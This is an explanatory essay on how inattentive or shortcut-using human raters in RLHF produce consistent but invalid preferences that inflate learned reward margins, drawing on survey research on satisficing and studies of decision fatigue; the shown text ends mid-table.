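# Consistent choices from inattentive raters: how satisficing distorts rewards learned from human preferences

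## How choices become rewards, and what consistency is taken to mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, chiefly chatbots and other language models, on people's judgements of what those systems produce. Developers use it when nobody can write down a rule for a good answer but most people can tell a better answer from a worse one. People usually judge by choosing between two responses. Developers turn these choices into a numerical score, called the reward, and then train the system to produce responses that score highly.

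The raters who make these choices are often paid by the task, and they do not give every comparison the thought it needs. Survey researchers call this satisficing, which means giving an answer that is good enough to get by. A rater who satisfices may choose at random or follow a simple rule, such as picking the longer response. Unlike random choices, which contradict one another, choices made by a rule agree, and the usual method of computing rewards turns that agreement into a high score.

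### The rater's task

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the process into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Finally, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

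In the standard task, a person reads a context and selects the better of two AI responses shown side by side (Wu, 2026, *Aligning to Illusions*). Some projects vary this to save time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI used a team of about 40 contractors to build InstructGPT. To train the reward model, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. The reward model learned from the pairwise choices contained in each ranking, of which there are 36 when nine responses are ranked.

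Some interfaces also ask how much better the preferred response is. Lambert describes five-point and eight-point scales for this, but in most projects the developers reduce the answer to a winner and a loser before training. Meta's Llama 2 team included the strength of each preference as an extra term in training, but the Llama 3 team removed it after seeing diminishing improvements. Training therefore usually keeps only one bit of each judgement, which, as Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) note in *ResponseRank*, gives the direction of a preference but not its strength. According to *PEBS* (2026), a paper on differences between raters, the standard objective also pools everyone's preferences and drops the record of who made which choice, so the fitted margins blend the preferences of different raters.

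Many developers now have AI models make some of the comparisons. Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown, though human data is still used. Some developers also skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, points out that DPO keeps the same link between choices and reward differences. The arithmetic below therefore applies to DPO as well.

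### The Bradley–Terry formula

Getting from winners and losers to scores takes a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and served originally to rank items from paired comparisons. Each item has a positive "strength", and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If one writes each strength as the exponential of a score r, the rule becomes

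P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The scores r_A and r_B are the rewards. Only the difference between them matters: adding ten to every reward leaves every probability where it was. That difference is the reward margin, and solving the formula for it gives

margin = r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability of choosing A. The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of choosing A, so the margin is the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds for short. Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT's rewards in just these terms.

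| Share of choices that go to A | Odds | Reward margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
| 98% | 49 to 1 | 3.89 |

A small gain in consistency adds much more to the margin when the choices are already nearly unanimous. Moving from 50% to 51% adds 0.04, while moving from 98% to 99% adds 0.70.

A reward model learns these margins by minimizing its training loss. For each pair, the loss is −ln σ(m), where m is the winner's reward minus the loser's and σ is the logistic function in the formula above. Suppose many raters judge the same pair and A wins a share p of the comparisons. If m now stands for A's reward minus B's, the average loss is −p ln σ(m) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(m)). Its slope with respect to m is σ(m) − p, so the average loss is lowest when σ(m) = p, which again makes the margin the log-odds of p.

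In large-scale RLHF, however, Kaufmann and colleagues observe that each comparison typically appears only once, and Wu describes the working assumption that one annotation per pair is enough. The share p can't be estimated from a single choice. Taken alone, one choice would push the margin up without limit, since a larger margin always fits a single win better. Pairs in which a similar response lost limit the margin. The reward model has to infer the strength of a preference by generalising across similar comparisons. If responses that correct a user's arithmetic win nearly every time they appear, correcting arithmetic earns a large margin, even though no rater saw the same pair twice.

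### From consistent to strong

The formula can be derived from a model that assumes people contradict themselves because of random error. A rater attaches some value to each response, a random error disturbs each value at the moment of choosing, and the rater picks the response with the higher total. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. Other error distributions lead to other formulas, as the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes.

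*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) represents the size of these errors with an explicit scale, s, common to both responses. The log-odds of choosing A are then the gap in value divided by s. A 98% choice rate can come from a gap of 3.89 with errors of scale 1, or from a gap of 1.10 with errors of scale 0.28, which would describe a rater with a milder preference who makes smaller errors. Ordinary reward modelling sets the scale to 1 for everybody, so it measures the strength of a preference only by how consistently the rater chooses. It therefore assigns someone who chooses A over B 98% of the time a preference about three and a half times as strong as someone who chooses A 75% of the time.

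*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the usual reading, in which equal rewards produce a choice probability of one half and larger gaps make the preference more reliable. This fits common sense, since people waver between two similar coffees but not between ten dollars and a hundred. Reward learning reasons in the opposite direction, inferring a large gap from reliable choices. This inference assumes that **inconsistency comes only from closeness in value**. If anything else can make a person waver, or keep them from wavering, then consistency no longer measures the gap.

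Economists faced this problem before AI developers did. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, state that nobody can infer preferences from noisy choices without assuming something about how the noise is distributed. The source of the noise is also unsettled. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, compare two rival explanations, strength of preference and deliberate randomisation.

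Xing's model makes it easy to see what the assumption shuts out. In it, the log-odds of a choice are

log-odds = η + β × Δ

Here Δ is the difference in value that the rater would find after considering everything relevant. The multiplier β represents attention, and η represents any influence unrelated to that difference, such as habit, the order of the responses or eye-catching formatting. Interpreting the log-odds as value assumes that η is zero and β is the same for every pair.

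Suppose that β varies instead. One pair has a large difference, Δ = 4, but gets almost no attention, β = 0.05. Another has a tiny difference, Δ = 0.2, and gets full attention, β = 1. Both have log-odds of 0.2, so raters split 55 to 45 on each. Xing calls the first pair "hard because hidden" and the second "hard because close", and both come out as near-ties under Bradley–Terry.

A nonzero η is harder to spot. A steady taste for familiar formats or concise answers can fit the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly even when it is not the considered value the developer wanted, so the developer cannot detect the problem from the fit. More data of the same kind does not help, because Xing proves that for any set of rewards and any levels of attention, some set of default pulls reproduces the observed choice rates exactly.

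None of this makes the assumption foolish. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, who doubt that raters' answers always reflect real preferences, still allow that many RLHF tasks plausibly meet the conditions, particularly those with a clear difference in quality. They also accept that a rater who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference that is worth training on. Their quarrel is with extending the same reading to raters who have no preference at all, or whose choices follow wording or presentation order. Lambert's rule of thumb, that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias", leans the more comfortable way: lapses of attention would blur the signal without tilting it. (Lambert does also list biases to watch for, verbosity among them.)

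### Three raters

Three hypothetical raters illustrate the difficulty. They all judge pairs in which one response is better and a patient expert could tell which.

The careful rater reads both responses and picks the better one 75% of the time, making mistakes because the task is difficult. The conversion gives these pairs a margin of 1.10 in favour of the better response.

The **guessing rater** clicks without reading, so every response wins half the time and the margin is 0. Statisticians find this kind of bad rater the easiest to model. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), for instance, gives each rater a quality q and assumes that the rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula with probability q and chooses at random otherwise, so a guessing rater has a q of zero.

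The **length rater** glances at the two responses and picks the longer one 98% of the time, with an occasional slip of the mouse. This gives a margin of 3.89 in favour of the longer response. The rater is using a shortcut, a simple rule in place of the judgement asked for, and length is its cue. Such a rater has no natural place on a single scale from good judgement to random clicking. In Xing's terms, attention to value is zero, as it is for the guessing rater, but the default pull is very strong.

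The careful rater's 75% is how often they pick the *better* response, while the length rater's 98% is how often they pick the *longer* one. How often the length rater picks the better response depends on how often the longer response is better. If the longer response is better in half the pairs, the length rater is right half the time, the same as choosing at random.

If each of them sees the same pair again a week later, remembers nothing and chooses afresh, the careful rater repeats the earlier choice 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), the guessing rater 50% and the length rater 96%. Choice consistency is how reliably a rater chooses the same way when a comparison recurs. The length rater is far more consistent in this sense than the careful rater, who was the only one to do the reading.

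### Reliability and validity

Researchers who design tests and questionnaires distinguish a measurement's reliability, which is how repeatable it is, from its validity, which is whether it measures what it is meant to measure.

A shopper who wants the sweeter of two melons weighs both on the shop's scale and buys the heavier. The scale is highly reliable, since it will give the same readings all afternoon, but it measures weight. A friend who tastes a slice of each may have a different opinion ten minutes later, but that opinion is at least about sweetness. Heavier melons might tend to be somewhat sweeter, which would make the scale somewhat useful. Even then, its consistent readings show only that one melon is heavier, not how much sweeter it is.

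A rater who chooses by length can be consistent without measuring quality, just as a scale can give consistent readings without measuring sweetness. This can happen even when the rater isn't lazy. Ghafouri and colleagues describe someone who always understands "helpful" to mean "informative". That person may do very well on a retest, and the preferences are genuine, but they aren't about what the developers meant to ask.

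Agreement between raters, like a rater's agreement with their own earlier choices, measures only reliability. Ouyang and colleagues report that the contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and that a separate group, hired to check the results, agreed 77.3% of the time. Two length raters working independently would agree more often, on 96% of pairs.

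## Why low effort produces rules as well as random answers

A rater who wants to save effort needs a way to choose without reading carefully. They could guess at random, but most of the shortcuts that survey researchers have listed are rules. The researchers' theory comes from opinion surveys, in which people also answer long series of questions for little reward. Applying it to people who compare AI responses is an inference from a similar task.

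### From Simon to Krosnick

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea of satisficing in the 1950s. He proposed that people choose by following simple procedures. Economists usually assumed that people pick the best of all their options, but Simon argued that they cannot do the calculations this would take. Someone looking for a flat, for example, might set a maximum rent and a maximum commute, then take the first flat that meets both. In *Rule-following, expertise, and rationality*, Langlois (1998) compares the satisficer to a thermostat, which does very little work but behaves in a perfectly regular way.

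In *Satisficing*, Krosnick and Alwin (1987) applied the idea to a 1980 American survey that asked people how important it was for a child to have each of 13 qualities, such as honesty and good manners. Almost 10% of respondents gave all 13 the same rating, and another 10.9% gave the same rating to all but one or two. Some of them may have meant their answers, since all the qualities are desirable. But people with less education gave more uniform ratings, as one would expect if uniform ratings were a way of coping with a demanding question.

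In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick set out a general theory of satisficing that starts from what a careful answer requires. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, divide answering into four stages: people interpret the question, retrieve what they know and feel about it, combine this into a judgement, and report the judgement as an answer. Krosnick calls it optimising when someone carries out all four fully. Weak satisficing means carrying out all four less thoroughly, and strong satisficing means skipping retrieval and judgement altogether.

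Suppose a user has asked whether a tenant can end a lease early, and a rater must choose between two responses.

| Step | Optimising | Weak satisficing | Strong satisficing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret | Work out what the user needs and what the instructions mean by "better" | Skim the prompt | Glance at the prompt |
| Retrieve | Read both responses and recall or look up the law | Read one response and skim the other | Skip |
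| Integrate | Weigh accuracy, completeness and clarity | Settle on the first reason that comes to mind | Skip |
| Report | Click on the better response | Click on the one that seems good enough | Click on the one that looks right |

According to Krosnick and Presser's *Question and Questionnaire Design* (2009), someone who skips the middle steps looks in the wording of the question for a cue to an answer that is easy to select and "easily defended if necessary". The person chooses arbitrarily only if there is no such cue. Two AI responses to the same prompt nearly always differ visibly in length, layout or tone, so a rater comparing them would seldom lack a cue and have to choose arbitrarily.

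### Six ways to save effort

Krosnick listed six satisficing strategies in 1991. The table adds the nearest equivalent of each for someone choosing between two AI responses. These equivalents are extrapolations, and the loosest are those for agreeing with statements and endorsing the status quo.

| Strategy in a survey | Pattern in the answers | Nearest equivalent in a pairwise choice |
|---|---|---|
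| Take the first answer that seems reasonable | Early options on a written list gain | Pick the response read first |
| Agree with whatever the question asserts | "Agree", "yes" and "true" gain | Accept the response that makes its claims most confidently |
| Endorse the status quo | Keeping things as they are gains | Pick the response in the more familiar style |
| Give every item the same rating | Ratings do not vary | Report the same strength of preference every time |
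| Say "don't know" | "No opinion" gains | Choose "about the same", if the interface offers it |
| Choose at random | None | Click on either |

The first five strategies push answers in a direction that someone who knew the strategy could predict, while the last is a mental coin toss. A later review, *Survey Research* (Krosnick, 1999), mentions random selection only as something respondents could do "in the extreme".

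The difference between following a rule and answering at random is clearest in people's tendency to agree, because researchers can ask about a statement and then about its opposite. Krosnick reports that, on average across seven studies, 22% of people agreed with both and only 10% disagreed with both. If people had answered by tossing a coin, the two rates would have been about equal. The tendency to agree also persists in the same person, with a correlation of about 0.75 over one month and 0.67 over four months, though it falls to about 0.35 over four years.

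Agreement may have causes other than laziness. Some psychologists attribute it to an agreeable personality, and some sociologists to deference towards interviewers of higher status. Krosnick favours satisficing because people agree more when questions are difficult, when they are tired and when they have weaker cognitive skills. However, people who care less about the topic do not agree more often, which counts against his explanation.

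That exception bears on the theory's account of when people satisfice. Krosnick and Presser name three conditions:

- **Task difficulty** includes the difficulty of understanding the question and finding the relevant information, as well as distractions and a fast pace.
- **Ability** includes general skill at complex thinking, practice in thinking about the topic, and having a judgement ready beforehand.
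- **Motivation** depends on whether people enjoy thinking, care about the topic, believe that the answers will be useful and still have energy.

The evidence for difficulty and ability is stronger than the evidence for caring about the topic. Krosnick and Alwin expected parents to distinguish between the qualities of children more carefully than other people, but found no significant difference.

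AI comparisons can easily meet all three conditions. Comparing two long answers about tax law is difficult, especially for a rater who knows no tax law, and a rater paid by the task has a reason to hurry. Difficulty can make one rater less consistent, because they keep trying and make more mistakes, and another more consistent, because they fall back on a rule. The same pair could therefore look like a near-tie or a strong preference, depending on who judged it.

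### Why not just toss a coin?

A rater can see which response is longer in a second, but checking legal advice can take many minutes. *Why Bounded Rationality?* (Conlisk, 1996) surveys economic research on the limits of human reasoning. Conlisk argues that people use rules of thumb mainly because they often give an adequate answer with little effort, when a fuller analysis would take too much. He also concludes that people's reasoning errors are typically systematic, which psychologists attribute to their use of such rules.

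Some raters follow a rule even though guessing takes less effort, partly because a rule is easier to defend. If a supervisor questions a choice, the rater can say that the longer response was more thorough, and may well believe it. Admitting to clicking without looking could get the rater fired. A rule also does better than guessing whenever its cue, such as length, has some connection with quality.

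People are also bad at choosing at random. Asked to invent a series of coin tosses, they tend to switch between heads and tails too often. Krosnick reports studies in which people saw the options "agree" and "disagree" without a question and had to guess which answer the experimenter had in mind. They guessed "agree" much more often. People who say they are guessing on true-or-false questions also choose "true" more often than "false". A rater who intends to click at random will therefore probably favour one side of the screen or alternate between the two sides.

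Raters can also cut corners without knowing it. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick described a process they called attribute substitution, in which someone faced with a hard question about one property of a thing answers an easier question about another property, often without noticing. A visitor to an unfamiliar town who wonders which restaurant has better food may look at which one is fuller and feel that they have judged the food. In the same way, a rater asked which response is more helpful may instead judge which one looks as if more work went into it.

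Strong satisficing and attribute substitution can produce identical choices but call for different remedies. Better pay or a warning about spot checks might persuade a rater who is deliberately cutting corners to read both responses. These measures would be less effective with a rater who believes they have already judged helpfulness, and asking that rater how they chose would not reveal the substitution.

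### Heiner's argument: uncertainty makes behaviour regular

Even someone trying hard to be right might follow a rule. In *The Origin of Predictable Behavior* (1983), the economist Ronald Heiner argued that people who often misread their circumstances do better by limiting themselves to a few actions, which makes them predictable. Economists had commonly explained regular behaviour as the result of people choosing the best action each time, but Heiner argued that a perfectly informed person would adjust to every small change in circumstances and so seem erratic to an onlooker.

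Langlois (1986), in *Coherence and Flexibility*, sets out the argument as a test for whether a person should keep an action available at all. Let π be the probability that the action is the right one on a given occasion. Let r be the probability that the person takes it when it is right, and w the probability that they take it when it is wrong. If g is the gain from taking it rightly and ℓ the loss from taking it wrongly, the action is worth keeping when

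π × r × g > (1 − π) × w × ℓ

which is the same as

r / w > ((1 − π) / π) × (ℓ / g)

The left side measures how well the person can tell the right occasions from the wrong ones, and the right side is the minimum they need.

Suppose a rater normally chooses the longer response and is deciding whether ever to choose the shorter one. The shorter response is better in 30% of pairs, and gains and losses are equal, so the right side is 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.33. On ordinary pairs the rater recognises the better response 75% of the time, so r is 0.75, w is 0.25 and r / w is 3. This is above 2.33, so the rater does better by judging each pair. On technical pairs the rater's accuracy drops to 60%, and r / w drops to 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. The rater would now do better by always choosing the longer response, because that is right 70% of the time and their own judgement only 60%.

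On ordinary pairs this rater, like the careful rater described earlier, repeats a choice 62.5% of the time. On technical pairs, continuing to judge each pair would lower that to 52%, while switching to the rule raises it to 100%. The switch is a sensible response to knowing less, but anyone who reads consistency as strength of preference would conclude that the rater felt most strongly about the pairs they understood least.

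The argument has limits. In a later paper, Langlois and Thomas Miceli show that, when two actions have equal payoffs, a fixed rule is better than case-by-case judgement if the rule is right more often than the person is. If longer responses are better in only half of all pairs, any rater who can do better than chance should keep judging each pair rather than always pick the longer response. Greater uncertainty about which action is right therefore favours a rule only if it also lowers the person's accuracy, as Heiner assumed it would. Langlois and Miceli also show that, depending on how fast accuracy falls, a person might adopt a rule as uncertainty grows and then return to judging as it grows further.

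Langlois later raised another objection, that Heiner's argument may come down to limits on computation, since people who could calculate better would need fewer rules. He also pointed out that people follow rules in familiar situations, where practice has made fresh deliberation unnecessary. A rater who has compared thousands of recipes may therefore choose quickly and consistently because of expertise, though regular choices can also come from knowing too little to judge.

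### When a simple rule is a good one

Researchers disagree about how much harm rules of thumb do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes two schools of research. The school that Kahneman founded with Amos Tversky is best known for studying the errors these rules cause. The other, associated with the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, studies when they succeed. In one of its favourite examples, also a pairwise choice, a person who has heard of only one of two foreign cities guesses that it is the larger. The guess is usually right, because people talk more about large cities.

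Mousavi and Gigerenzer (2017) argue in *Heuristics are Tools for Uncertainty* that when nobody can calculate the risks, a simple rule can do better than a complex attempt to find the best option, if the rule suits the environment in which people use it. They call this fit ecological rationality. They reject the view that such rules are inferior strategies that people use only because their minds are limited.

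By that standard, "pick the longer response" may be a reasonable rule. If longer answers tend to be more complete, and are better in 70% of pairs, someone who always picks the longer one is right 70% of the time. The careful rater from the earlier example was right 75% of the time, with far more work. A developer who wanted only a rough idea of which responses were better might accept the lower accuracy.

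Combining several raters' choices widens the gap between careful raters and length raters. If three careful raters judge each pair and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time. Three length raters all pick the longer response, so they make the same mistakes. Their majority is still right only 70% of the time, and it is wrong about every pair in which the shorter response is better. They favor a response with an extra paragraph of padding as reliably as one that is longer because it includes a vital safety warning.

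How well a rule suits its environment can also change. Length may be a fair guide to quality when responses haven't been optimised for length. Once developers train a language model on choices that favour length, the model may produce longer responses that are no better, so length is no longer a fair guide.

### Cues that move with the response and cues that stay on the screen

Whether a shortcut distorts the learned rewards depends heavily on the cue it uses. A rater may use a response cue, such as length or a confident tone, which stays with the text wherever it appears on the screen, or a position cue, such as being on the left.

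Survey researchers have studied how answer order affects responses to questions with just two answers, the closest survey equivalent of a pairwise comparison. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) analysed 548 experiments from Gallup telephone polls. Each experiment randomly assigned about half of the respondents to hear the two answers in one order and the rest to hear them in reverse. On average, an answer gained only 2.19 percentage points when it came last. The last answer gained significantly in 19.2% of the experiments, and the first in only 1.8%. The effect was larger when the question or its answers were harder to understand, as expected from Krosnick's theory.

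When people read the options on paper or on a screen, the first option has the advantage. Krosnick found that every study of written options that detected an order effect for this kind of question showed an advantage for early options. People start at the top and look for reasons to accept each option. Most options are reasonable, so they soon find a reason and give the later options less thought. Listeners, by contrast, can think longest about the option they heard last. A rater who compares two AI responses on a screen is reading them, so weak satisficing would probably favour the response read first.

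A rater might see the same pair of responses twice. Response A has 300 words and response B has 120. A is on the left the first time, and B is on the left the second time.

| Rater's rule | Choice when A is on the left | Choice when B is on the left | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the left one | A | B | 50% |
| Pick the longer one | A | A | 100% |

Both raters always follow their rule. But developers train the reward model on which response won, and by that measure the rater who always picks the left one has contradicted themselves. If the software places responses at random, this rater's choices affect the rewards just as coin tosses would. The length rater picks A whichever side it appears on.

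Since most pairs appear only once, position effects have to cancel out across many similar pairs, which pulls the results towards an even split. Suppose careful raters pick the better response 75% of the time, and a shortcut replaces one in five of their choices. If the shortcut is to pick the response on the left, the better response wins 70% of the time, whatever its length. If the shortcut is to pick the longer response, the better response wins 80% of the time when it is longer and 60% when it is shorter.

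A preference for one side cancels out only if responses are placed at random. If the software always puts the newer model's response on the left, a preference for the left becomes a preference for the newer model, and it distorts the learned reward just as a preference for length does. Raters can also use both cues, for instance by picking the longer response when the difference in length is obvious and the left one otherwise. Showing some pairs again with the sides swapped would reveal the choices based on position, but not those based on length, because the same response would win both times.

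## Does fatigue push people towards shortcuts?

Raters may judge comparisons for hours at a stretch, and Krosnick expected people to satisfice more as they tire. But even if raters judge worse the longer they work, that doesn't show that they are falling back on rules. The distinction matters because only rules could make a tired rater look surer than a fresh one.

Suppose that the careful rater from the earlier example, who picks the better response 75% of the time, gets tired and reads only about half of the pairs, and that the longer response is better in half of all pairs. The rater's accuracy falls to 62.5% whether they guess on the unread pairs or pick the longer response, so someone who tracked only accuracy could not tell which they were doing. The chance that they would make the same choice if they saw a pair again starts at 62.5%. It falls to 53% if they guess but rises to 66% if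 they pick the longer response, so someone who tracked only consistency would think that a rater who chose by length had improved.

### Analysts and voters

Stock analysts make the same kind of judgement several times a day, and their forecasts can later be checked against reported earnings. In *Decision Fatigue and Heuristic Analyst Forecasts*, Hirshleifer, Levi and colleagues (2018) examined 386,924 forecasts of companies' annual earnings per share from 2002 to 2015. They compared the error in each forecast with the errors of other analysts covering the same company, and counted three shortcuts. An analyst herds if the new forecast lies between their previous forecast and the consensus, reissues if they leave the old forecast unchanged, and rounds if the forecast ends in a zero or a five.

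| Position in the analyst's day | Relative accuracy | Herds | Reissues | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 0.48 | 27.8% | 57.4% | 29.5% |
| Second | 0.39 | 30.1% | 63.8% | 29.8% |
| Third | 0.24 | 32.2% | 74.2% | 29.7% |
| Fourth | 0.19 | 35.3% | 82.2% | 31.0% |
| Fifth or later | 0.11 | 37.7% | 90.1% | 28.3% |

Relative accuracy is how many standard deviations smaller an analyst's error was than the median analyst's. As accuracy fell, analysts agreed more with their own earlier forecasts, by reissuing them unchanged, and with their colleagues' forecasts, by herding towards them.

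These raw averages exaggerate the effect because analysts who issue five forecasts in a day differ from those who issue one, and so do the companies they cover. When Hirshleifer and colleagues compared forecasts by the same analyst on the same day, accuracy still declined, but less than a third as steeply as it did across all analysts. Reissuing still increased, and herding increased slightly. Rounding increased only for companies with earnings above a dollar a share, and that result disappeared in a stricter analysis. The same-day comparisons rely on the 14% of days in the data when the analyst issued more than one forecast.

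Analysts also choose the order in which they make their forecasts. They may start with the companies they know most about and leave until later those on which they have nothing new to add. Reissuing the old forecast would then be sensible. The results barely changed when Hirshleifer and colleagues left out forecasts made just after a company had announced its earnings, but they accept that they cannot rule this explanation out.

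Augenblick and Nicholson (2016), in *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour*, compared votes on the same contest when it appeared at different places on the ballot. Voters did not choose its place, which depended on how many local issues there were to decide. The more decisions voters had already faced, the more often they abstained, voted for the status quo or picked the first candidate listed. Augenblick and Nicholson estimate that without this effect abstentions would fall by 8%, and that 6% of the propositions in their data would have passed instead of failing.

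All three responses resemble strategies on Krosnick's list. Officials can cancel out a preference for the first name, like any position cue, by rotating the names, but a preference for the status quo counts against a proposition every time. The ballots are the better evidence that people turn to rules as decisions pile up, because the voters did not arrange the decisions themselves. They are less clearly evidence about fatigue, since filling in a ballot takes much less time than a day's work, and a voter near the bottom may be impatient rather than tired.

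### Nurses on the telephone

Nurses on medical helplines are a closer match for raters, because they make similar but demanding decisions over long shifts. *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (Allan et al., 2019) analysed about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses at a Scottish helpline. The cautious decision was to have the caller see another health professional the same day, which is safe but uses up appointments. The odds of this decision rose by 5.5% with each call since a nurse's last break. They were 49% higher on average just before a break than just after the previous one. The number of calls and hours since the start of the shift made no significant difference, so rest seems to have removed whatever built up between breaks.

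Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) found no such effect in a larger Swedish study, *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. They chose their hypotheses and analyses before they had access to the data. They argue that decision fatigue is so loosely defined that researchers who look for it after seeing the data can describe many different patterns as examples of it.

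The researchers based their predictions on rational inattention theory, in which people weigh the benefit of more information against the mental effort of processing it. If tiredness makes processing harder, people gather less information and rely more on what they already expected. So a tired nurse should more often give a caller with chest pain the urgency rating that nurse usually gives for chest pain. The researchers called this usual rating the nurse's personal default, and it is about as direct a measure of a private rule as ordinary work records can provide. They also predicted that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings because that is the safer choice.

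The researchers compared nurses finishing a morning shift with nurses starting an afternoon shift. In the early afternoon, both groups took calls from the same pool, in close to random order. The morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, and the afternoon nurses had worked for 0.6 hours and taken about four. The researchers also compared calls just before a break with calls just after it, in busy stretches of work.

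| Comparison | Odds ratio for choosing the personal default | Difference in urgency, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| End of shift against start of shift | 1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) | 0.05 (−0.002 to 0.10) |
| Before a break against after it | 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) | −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) |

An effect of fatigue would show up as an odds ratio above 1 or a difference above 0. Each bracketed range has a 95% probability of containing the true value, according to the researchers' model. In all four tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect.

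The study covered 231,076 calls by 174 nurses, but each of the four tests used only between 2,779 and 9,648 calls. The result is still informative because Andersson and colleagues designed the tests to detect an odds ratio of 1.5, almost exactly the increase that Allan and colleagues reported between one break and the next. The Swedish nurses used software that guided them through the caller's symptoms, which may have kept their judgements consistent. The researchers also inferred breaks from gaps between calls, so they may have counted some paperwork as rest. That would make the comparison around breaks less reliable, but would not affect the one between shifts.

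Someone using a looser method could easily have found fatigue in the same data. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning and 21.1% at around midnight. But Andersson and colleagues show in their supplement that people call about different complaints at different hours, so the increase may be due to the callers rather than the nurses. Call length gave no clear sign of fatigue either. Nurses spent about 15 seconds less on each call at the end of a shift than at the start, but about 16 seconds more when nearing a break than just after one.

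*Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell, Allan and colleagues, 2025) covered 82 publications, 72 of them quantitative. Of the tests for decision fatigue, 45% found a significant effect. That is far more than the 5% or so that chance alone would usually produce, but researchers who choose their measure after seeing the data can get a high success rate without any real effect. The review also found that studies defined decision fatigue inconsistently and measured it poorly, so the 45% does not describe a single, well-defined effect.

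The theory that first led many researchers to expect decision fatigue is also disputed. In 1998 the psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues proposed the theory, called ego depletion, which holds that self-control uses up a limited mental resource. In 2016 Martin Hagger and a large group of laboratories repeated an ego-depletion experiment using a common plan and found no discernible effect. According to Hirshleifer and colleagues, critics replied that the task had not tired people enough, and Hagger continued to believe that ego depletion was real and similar to ordinary mental fatigue.

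The failed replication weakens one explanation of why tired people would use shortcuts, but they might also use them to save effort they could still spend. Hirshleifer and colleagues point out that the right incentive could improve the performance of someone who is saving effort, but not of someone whose resources have run out. A bonus could therefore fix the problem for raters who are saving effort, but only rest could fix it for those who are depleted. We can't tell from the analysts' forecasts which explanation applies.

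### Nine million annotations

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) followed people who label data for a living. They worked on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and had made about nine million annotations of photographs for a research dataset. The three tasks were writing short descriptions of parts of an image, writing questions about an image along with the answers, and checking whether other workers' questions and answers were right. The busiest 1% of those writing descriptions each worked the equivalent of 45 eight-hour days.

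Hata and colleagues found that quality hardly changed among workers who completed at least 100 tasks, although they had expected it to fall. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.6% for descriptions and from 88.4% to 87.5% for questions and answers, but rose from 88.1% to 89.0% for checking. The workers also got faster, cutting the time for each check from 4.5 seconds to under 3.4.

This is evidence against the idea that labellers steadily tire, but it is weak evidence about fatigue within a single long session. The researchers measured each worker's progress from first task to last, over weeks or months, and workers could stop at any time. Those who tired of the work early may have quit before reaching 100 tasks.

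The result also depends on the definition of accuracy. A description or answer was correct if a majority of other workers approved it, and a check was correct if it matched the majority's vote. If most workers used the same shortcut, they would have confirmed one another's answers. Hata and colleagues had three new workers vote on 15,000 items six months later, and they reached the same decision 99.3% of the time, which shows that the votes were repeatable. The researchers also judged 1,000 items themselves and agreed with the majority on 98.2%, which is evidence that the votes were right. So a shared shortcut probably didn't distort the majority decisions much on questions as simple as whether a photograph shows a dog.

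The scores of individual workers are less reassuring. The average checker matched the majority about 88% of the time. A worker who approved everything without looking would have scored about the same, because the majority approved about 88% of the questions and answers. Not everybody did this, because somebody had to reject the other 12%, but a score of 88% does not distinguish a careful checker from one who always clicks "yes".

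Hata and colleagues did find one shortcut directly, by measuring how varied each worker's writing was. Over the average worker's career, the share of two-word sequences that were distinct fell from 82.4% to 78.4% for descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% for questions. Most people's writing became only a little less varied, but about 7% of those writing descriptions and 2% of those writing questions were so repetitive that the researchers classed them as satisficers. These workers had settled on phrases that fit almost any picture, such as "a blue sky". Other workers would rightly mark such a phrase as correct, so the accuracy score didn't show that the writer had stopped describing what was distinctive about the image.

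To test whether workers were doing only the minimum needed for payment, Hata and colleagues had 1,134 new workers check descriptions in batches of 58. Each batch contained three test items with known answers, and the researchers rated each worker on their 30 most recent test items. They generally rejected batches from some workers if the rating was below 96%, and from others only if it was below 70%. Half of the workers could see their rating and the threshold, and the other half could see only whether the researchers had accepted their work.

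| | Could see rating and threshold | Could not |
|---|---|---|
| 70% threshold | 93.6% | 93.3% |
| 96% threshold | 95.2% | 94.2% |

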